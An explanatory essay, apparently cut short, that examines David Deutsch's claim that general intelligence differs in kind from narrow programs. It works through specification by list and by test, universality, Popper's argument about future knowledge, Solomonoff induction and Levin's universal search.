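# Whether general intelligence requires a different kind of computation from narrow computer programs

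## What would a different kind of computation be?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical computer program with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether it would be a bigger and better version of existing software or a different kind of program. The physicist David Deutsch holds that it would be a different kind. His 2012 Aeon essay *Creative blocks* contrasts a program that converts temperatures with one that produces a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity. A customer can specify beforehand what the converter should print for any temperature, but can't list the acceptable explanations of dark matter, because an explanation on the list would no longer be new. Critics reply that people already run many programs whose outputs nobody knows in advance. In the LessWrong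 thread *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, one reader objected that a program could generate hypotheses about dark matter and check them against existing data without anyone supplying the answer.

### Programs and specifications

In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) defined a computing machine as any physical system whose own motion takes it from an input state to an output state. People label these states. On a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter, the keys pressed to enter 100 are the input and the 212 on the display is the output. If the input determines the output, the machine computes a function, in this case f(C) = 9C/5 + 32. Many machines take two inputs, and one of them, the program, determines which function the machine computes of the other. A user can therefore turn a converter into a chess player by changing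 its program, without rewiring it.

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, while in a program that uses random numbers, the input determines only the probability of each output. This distinction matters little for general intelligence. Deutsch (2019) pointed out in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that an AGI that used a random-number generator would still be an AGI if someone replaced the generator with a pseudo-random one, which is a deterministic routine whose numbers only look random.

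A specification defines, before a program runs, what counts as a correct output for each input. It can give the acceptable outputs, as the formula does for the converter (specification by list), or it can give a way to check an output without naming it in advance (specification by test). For example, a person can check a proposed route through a maze by following it, even if nobody has yet found one that works.

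A narrow program is one that people build or train for one kind of task. The converter and chess engines are examples. Any chess position has a finite tree of possible continuations, and a chess engine searches for one that leads to checkmate or, failing that, a draw. The tree is far too big to search completely. According to Deutsch, every improvement since Alan Turing's first design of 1948 has come from confining the search more tightly to the branches likely to reach that goal, while the goal has stayed the same. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide mid-game to play the most interesting continuation instead of the winning one, or invent another game.

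In the abridged version of his essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published, Deutsch said a program is not an AGI if it lacks even one cognitive ability characteristic of people. He singled out the ability to create new explanations, meaning accounts of how and why something is so, rather than predictions or rules of thumb. For example, someone who has watched the sun rise every day can predict that it will rise tomorrow, but someone who knows that the Earth turns on a tilted axis can also work out why it does not rise in an Arctic midwinter.

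### Universal computers

Most calculating machines before the twentieth century could do only the job they were built for. Deutsch (2018), in *The Mathematicians’ Misconception*, credited the nineteenth-century inventor Charles Babbage with finding the way past this limit. Babbage's Difference Engine could compute polynomials in one variable, such as x² + 3x + 1. He then realised that adding a few conceptually very simple features would give a machine that could compute essentially everything a modern computer can. Nobody built this second machine, the Analytical Engine, but his colleague Ada Lovelace foresaw that it could produce music and art and play chess.

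Turing gave the idea its mathematical form in 1936. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with a paper strip divided into squares, each holding a symbol, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the rules use the current symbol and the machine's internal state to determine what the machine writes, which way it moves and what state it enters next. Because the table is finite, another machine's strip can hold it as symbols. Turing described a single machine that reads any such table and carries out its rules. A universal computer is one that can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.

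Phones and supercomputers are both universal in this sense. A supercomputer's processor may perform in one step an operation that a phone's processor lacks, but the phone can get the same result by combining several simpler operations. It will take longer and may run out of memory, and the difference can be enormous in practice. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*David Deutsch*), the physicist David Deutsch gave the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Some cases would take longer to solve than the universe will last. But extra speed does not change which functions a machine can compute. Deutsch observed in 1985 that, memory limits aside, designers soon reach a point where more hardware adds no new functions.

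Universal computers cannot compute every function. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so one could in principle put all programs in a numbered list. No numbered list can include every function from whole numbers to whole numbers. Given any list of such functions, one can define a function that differs from the first at 1, from the second at 2, and so on, so it is not on the list. Some functions therefore have no program, including those that would answer the families of yes-or-no questions that mathematicians call undecidable.

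The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church proposed in 1936, describes the limits of what programs can do. In a common formulation, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. A computation is effective if a clerk could do it with pencil and paper by following a routine that requires no ingenuity. Mathematicians cannot prove the thesis, because the idea of a routine is informal, but almost all of them accept it. The thesis does not by itself imply anything about brains, and some of the theses that now share its name are only distantly related to it.

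Deutsch's physical version is one of these relatives, and it applies to brains. His 1985 principle is that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that can exist, given enough time and memory. A brain is such a system, so some program can reproduce what it does, and AGI must be possible. Under classical physics, a Turing machine does not satisfy the principle, because physical quantities vary continuously and a machine that works with separate symbols can only approximate them. Deutsch therefore based the principle on a universal quantum computer. A quantum computer can compute the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine and differs only in speed.

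In his 2018 talk, Deutsch said that he had proved Turing's conjecture from quantum theory. He was more guarded in his 1985 paper, where he argued that quantum theory is compatible with the principle and called the principle an empirical assertion, comparable to the laws of thermodynamics. He also granted that a physical device could, without contradiction, compute a function that no Turing machine can. The physicist Michael Nielsen introduced the principle to explain what he considers one of the most interesting open problems in science. The case for AGI from universality is therefore strong, but it depends on physics and could in principle turn out wrong.

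Some readers doubt that universality extends to thought. A critic of Deutsch argued in Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* that no list of atomic arrangements defines all possible vehicles or all possible games, so a perfect physical description would miss much of what people think about. That may be true of descriptions, but a simulated brain would recognize games by whatever process the original brain uses, without needing a definition. A commenter on the same post added that a computer simulating the water cycle does not get wet. The comparison works less well for explanations, because other physicists could read and test a simulated physicist's theory of dark matter like any other theory. Whether the simulation would feel anything is a separate question.

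### Three meanings of "different in kind"

People who say general intelligence differs in kind from existing software may mean that minds do something no computer can, that an AGI needs a new class of algorithm, or that engineers must build it by a new method.

The best-known argument that minds exceed computers comes from the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. It relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and mechanical rules of proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, a true statement that the system cannot prove. If a program captured all of a mathematician's reasoning, it would amount to a formal system, F, with its own Gödel statement, G. The mathematician can apparently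 see that G is true, but F cannot prove it, so the mathematician is not F. The same argument applies to any other program. The standard reply, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that Gödel's theorem establishes only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent. Since F is supposed to be the mathematician's own reasoning, this means knowing that one's own reasoning contains no hidden contradiction. People do contradict themselves, and Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Without independent knowledge that their reasoning is consistent, human mathematicians can establish only the conditional statement, as F can.

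The Conscious Entities critic reached a similar conclusion without relying on Gödel. The critic argued that a thinker must recognise the things a rule applies to before applying it. If recognition also followed rules, it would need a prior act of recognition, and so on without end. The critic concluded that recognition follows no rules and that no algorithm can perform it. A commenter answered that the regress stops if each level of recognition is more primitive than the one above and the lowest is hardwired. This seems right, because a thermostat responds to heat without first identifying it as heat.

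Deutsch holds that all thinking is a form of computation, so people and AGIs can think the same thoughts, limited only by speed and memory. In his interview with Patel, he considered the suggestion that love or mathematical insight depends on special hardware in the brain. He replied that any such part works by exchanging electrical and chemical signals with its neighbours, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could replace it. He also does not find it plausible that the brain owes its abilities to quantum computation or to unknown physics beyond quantum theory. Penrose, by contrast, looked to undiscovered physics for the source of mathematical insight.

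Deutsch holds that an AGI would need a new class of algorithm, or step-by-step procedure. On this view, an AGI would run on an ordinary computer and use the same elementary operations as a spreadsheet, but in an arrangement that nobody has yet discovered. He wrote in 2012 that an AGI's functionality would be "qualitatively different" from that of any other program. The summary of a later talk, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, includes the stronger statement that, as a computer program, AI is the opposite of AGI.

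If general intelligence requires a different kind of computation, an AGI must have some property that every narrow program lacks and that programmers can't produce just by adding functions, speed or memory. A new algorithm isn't enough, since sorting a list and compressing a photograph also take different algorithms, and nobody thinks they are different kinds of computation. Babbage crossed a boundary of this sort when a few extra features took him from polynomials to all computable functions, which no number of additional gears of the old kind would have done. Deutsch expects something similar for AGI. He argues that because humans can create explanations and chimpanzees cannot, the relevant information must lie in the small genetic difference between them, and a single idea may be all that is missing. A LessWrong reader pointed out that this doesn't follow, because the difference might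 be only the last of several ingredients, useless without the others that chimpanzees already have.

Deutsch's main candidate for the special property is that an AGI would create its own objectives. A critic on LessWrong argued that creativity is just search, which another reader there called correct but unhelpful. Deutsch agrees that the pursuit of understanding is, in the broadest sense, a search through a space of ideas, but he denies that this search has a predetermined goal, since goals are themselves ideas that a thinker invents and revises along the way. The dispute is then about whether a search that can revise its own goals belongs to a new class of algorithm. One commenter on the Conscious Entities post imagined engineers joining many narrow problem-solvers together, adding a component that chooses between them, and letting it keep any of its mistakes that happen to solve new problems.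 If the result had general intelligence, there would be no sharp boundary between it and narrow programs. Another commenter replied that a box can produce glucose without photosynthesis, so two systems with the same outputs may still work differently. That is correct, but the difference in kind would then be only in how the program works, not in what it can do.

Deutsch also holds that engineers must build an AGI by a new method. They normally state an objective, measure how well a program meets it and adjust the program until it succeeds. He argued in 2019 that they will have to abandon this technique because an AGI has no fixed, testable criterion of success, and he compared building one to raising a child. Either the method or the algorithm could be new without the other. Engineers might find a wholly new algorithm by ordinary testing, or they might have to develop a familiar kind of learning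 program in a new way.

SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes a conversation between Deutsch and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on 24 September 2025. Altman proposed a case in which a future model solves quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with gravity, and explains why it chose that problem and how it solved it. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch accepted that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, although he maintains that nobody can test for AGI as one tests a piece of software. The two positions are compatible, and he wrote in 2019 that people would know an AGI when they saw one, but that this partial ability to recognise success would not help them to create it.

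The claim about method therefore has two parts that need support. The first is that no specification, by list or by test, captures general intelligence. The second is that engineers cannot produce a generally intelligent program by aiming at something else that they *can* specify. Human evolution is a possible counterexample to the second part. A LessWrong reader noted that natural selection produced beings who pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, although nothing in the process was aimed at passing it. Deutsch's own account of prehistory supports the same objection. He argues that selection favoured people who preserved existing knowledge by imitating one another, and that they became creative because nobody can copy a complicated new skill without guessing what its parts are for. If so, selection for faithful copying produced minds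 capable of new explanations. Evolution had vastly more time than any engineer, and its success does not prove that a programmer could repeat it. But when Deutsch considers evolving an AGI from simulated apes, he mainly objects to the suffering the experiment would cause and does not argue that it would fail.

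## Why does David Deutsch say general intelligence cannot be specified in advance?

Deutsch made this argument in pieces over about a decade. The dark-matter example comes from his 2012 Aeon essay. His 2019 essay adds claims about tests, goals and what a program might never think. The shortest version is in an interview with a Dutch research organisation, TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022). Put together, the steps are roughly these:

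1. An AGI must have every cognitive ability characteristic of people, including the ability to create new explanations.
2. An explanation is new only if nobody, including the programmer, already had it.
3. Anyone who lists the acceptable explanations beforehand already has them.
4. So no list of acceptable outputs can specify this ability.
5. A fixed test cannot replace the list, because no criterion picks out true explanations, or even probably true ones.
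6. A fixed goal cannot replace the test, because thinkers invent and revise their own goals.
7. A thinker must be free to consider any idea, so nobody can prove in advance which ideas it will never have.
8. Every existing program does have a function that someone can specify.
9. So an AGI would differ in kind from every existing program, and engineers cannot build one in the usual way.

### The dark-matter example

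If a program prints an explanation of dark matter from the customer's list, the customer learns nothing new. Any other output counts as an error, even if it is the right answer. So no program can match the list and also give the customer what he wanted.

Physicists have a list of candidates for dark matter, including light particles called axions and heavier particles that barely interact with ordinary matter. A program that worked out which candidate was right would be valuable, but it would be testing explanations that people had already created. A list of every possible text of up to a hundred pages would be finite and would contain every correct explanation short enough to fit, but nobody could mark the correct ones. Deutsch's point is that nobody can both list the acceptable explanations and identify them as acceptable.

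In the passage that readers quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, Deutsch concludes that only an algorithm with the right functionality would do, and that writing this algorithm is exactly what the customer wanted from the programmers. He rules out having the programmers discover the explanation themselves and hide it in the program, because then they would have done the creative work.

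He applied the same standard in 2022, when his interviewer at TNO mentioned that AI had discovered new antibiotics. Deutsch thought the programs had matched chemical properties with properties of cells or bacteria, which he did not count as explanatory knowledge. The interviewer then asked about programs that find regularities in complex data. Deutsch replied that programmers had already put the knowledge in, perhaps unintentionally, for example by deciding which data were relevant.

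This reply makes his view hard to test. Programmers always decide something, so a defender of Deutsch could credit them with any discovery a program makes. According to the Substack essay *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch holds that no behavioural test of AGI exists, so watching the program's behaviour would not settle the question either. One would have to look at how the program works and what its makers gave it, as people now do when they argue over discoveries by recent AI systems.

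### Popper's argument about future knowledge

Deutsch's reasoning about lists resembles an argument by the philosopher Karl Popper, whose theory of knowledge Deutsch follows. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that social scientists cannot predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and nobody can scientifically predict how knowledge will grow.

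To support the second premise, Popper claimed to have a logical proof that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. The predictor would always finish the prediction too late. A simpler version of the argument applies to new ideas. Suppose a physicist predicts on Monday the exact theory that she will first think of on Friday. She has to state the theory to make the prediction, so she has already thought of it on Monday, and the prediction is false.

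The contradiction arises only if she predicts the content of the theory. She can consistently predict that she will have a new theory by Friday, or that it will be about galaxies. Deutsch uses "prediction" for a conclusion that follows from existing explanations, and "prophecy" for a claim to know what nobody can know yet. Walker took up this distinction in *Against Bayesianism*, in an interview with Deutsch.

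Popper's argument is about predicting one's own future knowledge, but a programmer is predicting what a program will do. People can often predict what someone else will discover. For example, a chemistry teacher knows what her students will conclude from an experiment and can write down the acceptable conclusions before the lesson. To apply the argument to programmers, Deutsch has to assume that the programmer, unlike the teacher, does not already have the explanation.

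Deutsch's argument also has to account for a programmer who runs a copy of the AGI on a faster computer. If the AGI is deterministic and the copy gets the same inputs, the copy will reach the same explanation sooner, and the programmer can announce it before the original reaches it. But the copy created the explanation, and the programmer learned it from the copy. Popper said that his result also covers societies of interacting predictors. If the programmer, the program and its copies form one society, none of them can state an explanation before at least one of them has it.

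The argument works under these assumptions, but its conclusion depends on what the programmer knows as well as on the program. Suppose engineers build an AGI in 2030 and physicists solve the problem of dark matter in 2040. Someone then restores a backup of the AGI from 2030 and gives it the data that physicists had that year. The backup does the same computation and prints the same explanation as it would have in 2030, but the customer can now list that explanation in advance.

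The dark-matter example therefore cannot show by itself that an AGI computes differently from other programs. Deutsch needs the more general claim that, whatever list anyone writes at any time, an AGI could later produce a good explanation that is not on it. This would be a property of the program, and a temperature converter does not have it, because one formula covers all its correct outputs.

### Four claims that Deutsch runs together

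Deutsch often moves between four claims as if they were one. A program could satisfy some of them and not others.

The dark-matter example supports the claim that nobody can list the acceptable outputs. Deutsch said in the TNO interview that "if you could specify it, you'd already have the answer". This is true of any unsolved problem, including the maze whose route nobody has found. People may still be able to recognise a solution that they could not have specified.

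Deutsch also wrote in 2019 that an AGI has "no fixed, testable criterion for what shall be a successful output". His main example is the Turing test, which needs a judge who can already think. He imagined a huge online project in which a program improves by talking to human judges. The project would rely on the assumption that the longer a judge remains unsure whether the program is a person, the closer it is to being one, and he saw no reason to expect that. He also pointed out that nobody can set a test for disobedience, because a program that disobeys on command is doing as it was told. These examples show that some tests fail, but not that every test must. Whether a programmer could specify an AGI by a test is a separate question.

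Deutsch also claims that an AGI has no fixed goal. He said of a person's search for understanding that "there is no predetermined objective of this search". In 2025 he again described human thinking as primarily a matter of choosing motivations, according to The Decoder. Having no goal is different from having no test. A weather simulation has no goal, since it only calculates how air pressure and temperature change, but a forecaster can check its output against the next day's weather. A scientist might spend her whole life pursuing a fixed goal, such as finding out what dark matter is, without having any test that would show for certain that she had succeeded.

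The last claim is about what a program will never output or think. Deutsch grants that an ordinary AI's choices can also be hard to predict without running it, but he thinks an AGI has the additional property that there is "no way of proving, from its initial state ...". This claim has to be about thoughts rather than printed outputs, because an AGI connected to a display that can show only digits will provably never print a word, although it may think of many.

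Deutsch adds that the only alternative to a proof is to run the program. But running it for a year shows only what it thought in that year. A run could rule out a thought only if the program stopped, or returned to an earlier state and began to repeat itself. It is a question for the theory of computation whether ordinary programs also lack such proofs.

The claim about exclusions is connected with Deutsch's opposition to building constraints into an AGI. In the abridged essay published by the Oxford Martin School, he says that people who try to make a program incapable of violating predetermined constraints are trying to remove its creativity. But a thinker could have limits that nobody designed. Perhaps some ideas are forever beyond a particular person, and someone with a complete description of her brain could prove it. Nobody has proved this about any human being, but that may only be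 because nobody has such a description.

### Conjecture and criticism

Deutsch's case against tests and fixed goals depends on Popper's account of how people learn. Popper held that people start with a problem, guess at an explanation and then look for faults in it, rather than deriving theories from observations. They discard most of their guesses, and may still find faults later in the ones they keep.

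Deutsch thinks that all thinking works like this, including the learning of everyday skills. He gives the example of someone watching an elder cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling to put in it. To copy this successfully, the learner has to guess what each action is for. Deutsch argues that Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical rule for changing one's beliefs in the light of evidence, cannot supply these guesses. The rule is

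P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. Suppose the learner thinks it equally likely that the groove is meant to hold kindling or to decorate the wood. The elder then puts kindling in it. If this had a probability of 0.9 on the first hypothesis and 0.1 on the second, the learner should now be 90% confident that the groove is for kindling. But perhaps the groove is really there to guide a stick, which the elder will rub along it to make heat. If the learner never thought of this, the rule cannot suggest it.

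One reader in the LessWrong thread mentioned that the physicist E. T. Jaynes recommended reserving some probability for "other hypotheses" as a remedy. The learner could then detect that something is missing, but not what it is.

Other readers there said that Deutsch had overlooked a much more powerful method, Solomonoff induction. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could have produced the data. A program n bits long gets an initial weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times its weight. As data arrive, the method drops every program that disagrees with them. It needs no new guesses, because it starts with every hypothesis that a computer can express.

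Solomonoff induction also deals with one of Deutsch's best-known examples. He recalled seeing thousands of calendars on which the year began with 19, and not being surprised when one began with 20, and concluded that people do not simply expect the future to resemble the past. A LessWrong reader answered that a system that had seen all the dates from 1900 to 1999 could work out how digits change and count 2000 as a plausible next year. The reader is right that induction need not be as crude as in Deutsch's example. But no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction in full, because it has to consider infinitely many programs, and no general procedure can tell which of them will ever produce an output. The thread's readers agreed that practical versions would need to be faster. Most of what Deutsch means by creativity is finding a good hypothesis without trying an astronomical number of bad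 ones, and Solomonoff induction does not explain how to do that.

Popper's account does not explain it either. The Conscious Entities post objected that Popper tells people to keep a hypothesis until someone refutes it, but not which hypotheses to consider from a possibly infinite number. Deutsch would probably accept this as a description of the unsolved problem. He thinks Popper's philosophy shows what an AGI must be able to do, but he does not claim to know the algorithm.

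Criticism has to be creative too. Einstein's theory of gravity implies that light bends near the Sun, so astronomers could test it by photographing stars during an eclipse. Nobody could have listed that test before there was a theory that implied it. If good criticism always depends on the explanation being criticized, a fixed list of tests will be incomplete for the same reason as a fixed list of explanations.

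Deutsch does offer a general standard for explanations. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he says that a good explanation is hard to vary, which means that changing its details would spoil it. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad while her daughter is in the underworld. A storyteller could replace the sadness with anger, or Demeter with another god, and the myth would explain winter just as well. The explanation that the Earth's axis is tilted cannot be altered so easily. It also implies that the seasons are reversed in the southern hemisphere, which the myth does not.

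Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, turned to Deutsch's "hard to vary" standard for explanations because AI systems struggled to extrapolate beyond their training data, whereas scientific theories sometimes predict things nobody has observed. If someone could turn "hard to vary" into a formula, programmers would have a fixed test for good explanations, which would contradict Deutsch's claim that no such test exists. For now, applying the standard still requires a judge who understands the explanation. A commenter on LessWrong's *The worldview of David Deutsch* considered the standard a form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories, and more subjective than measuring the length of a program. The commenter added that neither standard explains why simpler theories should be true.

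Deutsch says that an AGI has no specifiable functionality, but also that programmers must work out its functionality in detail before they can build one. The blog post *Aeon Magazine* (2014) quotes him comparing hopes of building one without that understanding to expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly if they are built tall enough. The two claims are compatible if he means that programmers can describe the process of conjecture and criticism but not the outputs it should produce.

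### Why chess engines are the opposite case

A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so the next four moves by each side can go about 35⁸, or 2.3 trillion, ways. Classic chess engines use a method called alpha-beta pruning to avoid examining most of them. Suppose the engine has found a move that keeps the game level. It then examines a second move and finds that the opponent could reply by capturing its queen without losing anything in return. The second move is therefore worse than the first, so the engine can skip the opponent's other replies to it. If the engine always examines the best moves first, it examines about 3 million lines of play instead of 2.3 trillion, and its choice is as good as if it had examined them all.

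The engine can skip these lines only because its goal is fixed. If it could decide that losing the queen would make the game more beautiful, it could no longer dismiss the second move after seeing one reply. This is why Deutsch says that a chess engine's inability to have certain thoughts is how it plays. He exaggerates when he credits every improvement in chess engines to narrower search. Faster processors also made engines stronger by letting them examine more positions, though the engines' goal stayed the same.

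Deutsch told TNO that a computer player can consider billions of possibilities, while a human player considers only a few hundred because he tries to understand the position and then speculates. A human champion can write a book about how he won, whereas the engine does not know what it has done. Deutsch did not think engineers could close this gap by adding explanations to existing systems. A program might diagnose cancer and point out what it had detected in the X-ray, but he considered this a move away from AGI. A doctor might suspect a new disease and explain how it develops.

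A grandmaster in a tournament may want only to win and may reject bad moves as strictly as a chess engine does. Deutsch distinguishes the two by what the grandmaster could do instead, which a record of the game would not show.

### The jump to universality

Deutsch does not expect chess engines, or any other narrow programs, to become generally intelligent through small improvements. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that some systems improve gradually until one more change makes them universal, or able to do everything in their domain. Number systems are one of his examples. Writing 1,000 in tally marks takes a thousand strokes. Roman numerals shorten this to M, but writing ever larger numbers takes ever more Ms or new symbols. Ten digits whose values depend on their position are enough to write every whole number. The step from Babbage's Difference Engine to his Analytical Engine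 was also a jump to universality.

Deutsch thinks that the ability to explain also came in a jump. He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that anyone can explain, given enough time and memory. In his interview with Patel, he defended the view that this is true of all people and contrasted them with apes. He relies on the psychologist Richard Byrne's research on gorillas. According to the account that the Oxford Martin School published, this research showed that apes can learn useful behaviours from one another without understanding what the behaviours are for.

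The reader in the LessWrong thread claims that humans have one ingredient on top of several they share with chimpanzees. If so, adding that ingredient to a chimpanzee would produce a sudden jump in ability, but adding it to a computer that lacked the others might achieve nothing. The objection allows for a jump in evolution but undermines Deutsch's conclusion that engineers may be only one idea away from general intelligence. His own examples also depend on earlier ingredients. Babbage, for instance, needed only a few more features because he already had a design for a machine that did arithmetic.

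Some readers also doubted that there was a jump. One recalled the view that human intelligence works much like that of other animals, and that people achieve more mainly because they are better at passing on what they learn. The same person had read that chimpanzees sometimes invent better tools, such as spears for hunting bush babies (small primates), but that these inventions rarely last because chimpanzees spread them by accident instead of teaching one another. On this view, small improvements in teaching could have had enormous effects over many generations without any sudden change in what an individual could think.

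It is hard to decide between these views from the history of technology. Deutsch says that early humans could already create explanations but made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years because their cultures suppressed new ideas. If he is right, ability could have jumped without any sudden change in the tools that archaeologists find. His case for the jump then depends on there being no stable halfway point between explaining nothing and being able to explain anything. Roman numerals were such a halfway point for number systems, and Deutsch has not shown that explanation lacks one.

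### The strongest version of the argument

The most defensible version of Deutsch's argument is that, whatever list of explanations, test or goal people fix in advance, an AGI could come up with a good explanation that is missing from the list, that the test would wrongly reject, or that the goal would give it no reason to look for. It could recognise the explanation as good by standards it had worked out itself, and nobody could prove beforehand that any particular idea was beyond it. For every narrow program, by contrast, some list, test or goal covers everything the program is meant to do. This version of the argument does not rely on any claim about chimpanzees or on whether anyone knows the answer to a particular question.

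In this version, the difference between AGI and other software depends on what a program can do with its own standards, so output that surprises an observer is not enough to establish the difference. This version would fail if one fixed test could recognise explanations of every kind, including those that use ideas nobody has had yet. It would also fail to separate AGI from other software if ordinary programs already had the same properties. Even if it is correct, engineers might still produce an AGI by training a program towards a fixed objective, provided the finished program could question that objective.

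## Must a programmer know a program's outputs to specify it?

Deutsch told TNO that anyone who could specify a new explanation would already have it. If specifying means listing the acceptable outputs one by one, he is right, but the same would then be true of almost any program worth running. In 2022, for example, the Google engineer Emma Haruka Iwao announced that the 100-trillionth decimal digit of pi is 0, after a computation of about 158 days. Nobody knew that digit when the program started, but Iwao could still specify exactly what the program should print, because the definition of pi fixes every digit.

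Deutsch could answer that the formulas for pi already contain the knowledge and the computer only does the calculation. That is a fair description of pi and the temperature converter, and nobody has a formula that turns telescope data into explanations of dark matter. But a programmer doesn't always need a formula for the answer, because sometimes being able to recognise the answer is enough.

### Two problems that come with a check

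In 1876, the mathematician Édouard Lucas proved that 2⁶⁷ − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, is not a prime number. It is therefore the product of two smaller whole numbers, but Lucas's method did not identify them. Frank Nelson Cole announced in 1903 that they are 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287.

Anyone can check this factorization with one long multiplication, which takes 108 single-digit products and some addition. Finding the factors by dividing by each prime number in turn would take more than ten million divisions. Between 1876 and 1903, mathematicians knew that a correct output existed and could say exactly what would count as one (two whole numbers greater than 1 with the right product), but they didn't know what the two numbers were.

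Formal proofs are similar. A formal proof is a series of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Suppose that next(y) means the number after y, and that there are two rules for addition: x + 0 = x, and x + next(y) = next(x + y). Here is a proof that 2 + 2 = 4:

1. 2 + 2 = next(2 + 1), by the second rule.
2. 2 + 1 = next(2 + 0), by the second rule.
3. 2 + 0 = 2, by the first rule.
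4. So 2 + 2 = next(next(2)) = next(3) = 4.

A program that checks a proof only has to match each line against the rules. Finding a proof is much harder. If there are 20 ways to continue at each step, there are 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹, possible proofs of 30 steps. A computer that tried a billion per second could need more than two trillion times the age of the universe to try them all, but it could check any one of them in 30 steps. Mathematicians knew from the seventeenth century what a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would have to establish, but Andrew Wiles did not complete one until 1994.

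In both examples, a programmer can completely specify the output without knowing it. So the premise that specifying an answer requires already knowing it is false when the programmer specifies the answer by giving a test it must pass.

### Levin's universal search

A programmer who has a test does not even need to know how to look for the answer. Leonid Levin (1973), in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, studied problems of this type. He observed that an algorithm for solving them may exist and still be of no practical use, because of the "fantastically large amount of work" it requires. He also found a single method that works on all of them, now known as Levin search or universal search:

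1. Take every possible program, written as a string of 0s and 1s.
2. Run all of them in parallel, giving a program that is l bits long a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the computer's time. Each extra bit halves a program's share.
3. Whenever a program prints something, run the test on it.
4. Stop at the first output that passes.

No computer can run infinitely many programs at once, so in practice the search goes in rounds. In round k, the computer runs every program of up to k bits, and a program of l bits gets 2ᵏ⁻ˡ steps. In round 12, for instance, a 10-bit program gets 4 steps and a 3-bit program gets 512. A program that never stops doesn't block the search, since it uses only its own share of the steps.

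Suppose some program of l bits would find the answer in t steps, including the time to test it. The search succeeds no later than the first round that gives this program t steps, which is the first round k for which 2ᵏ is at least 2ˡ × t. If no program in the programming language is the beginning of another, the programs' shares of round k add up to at most 2ᵏ steps. All the earlier rounds together take less than that. The whole search therefore takes at most a small multiple of 2ˡ × t steps. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives the bound in this form, taking the program to be the fastest one that solves the problem.

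The factor 2ˡ depends on the program's length, not on the size of the problem. If a short, fast method of factoring exists, Levin search will factor a number of any size at most 2ˡ times more slowly than the method does, even though nobody has discovered it. Computer scientists usually ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms, and by that standard Levin search is as fast as any method can be.

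The constant makes the search useless in practice. If the shortest useful program has 10 bits and runs for 1,000 steps, the search takes about a million steps, which is trivial. But 10 bits is little more than one typed character. If the program has 100 bits, or about a dozen characters, and also runs for 1,000 steps, the search takes about 10³³ steps. A supercomputer that does 10¹⁸ steps a second would need 40 million years. For a program of 1,000 bits, still only a few lines of code, the constant alone is about 10³⁰¹.

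In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) himself criticized the theory of optimal search for ignoring constant factors completely. Since people do prove such theorems, he concluded that we must have "some quite efficient and quite universal guessing algorithms built-in", but he did not say what they are. He also asked whether the hardest problems of this type have an algorithm that no other could beat by a factor of ten, even on some infinite collection of cases.

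*The program is still there* (2026) describes Levin's bound as the canonical upper bound on program search, meaning that the search never needs more time than this. Someone who knows something about the problem may find the program much faster.

Levin search, an ordinary program that fits on a page, will solve any problem that has a solution and a quick test for checking it, given enough time and memory. This creates a difficulty for Deutsch, who holds that universal computers differ only in speed and memory. A brilliant mathematician would solve such a problem far sooner than Levin search, but both would eventually reach a correct answer. Deutsch can still say that the mathematician's algorithm belongs to a different class, but he can't support this by saying that nobody could specify the output, unless he turns to problems that have no test.

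According to Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002), Levin search is effective only if the computer can check answers quickly, and although many problems have the right form for it, some do not. Hutter extended the method with an algorithm that searches through formal proofs for a program that provably solves the problem and has a provable limit on its running time. The algorithm takes at most five times that limit, plus some enormous constants. This removes the need to check each answer, but someone still has to define the problem precisely enough to prove that a program solves it, and a problem like "explain dark matter" is not defined that precisely.

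### Generating and testing explanations

The reader in the LessWrong thread who wanted to generate hypotheses about dark matter and check them against data thought that even random hypotheses would work. A program could also suggest new experiments for the hypotheses that fit the data. He admitted that random guessing would be inefficient, but thought the only remaining problem was the engineering one of speeding it up.

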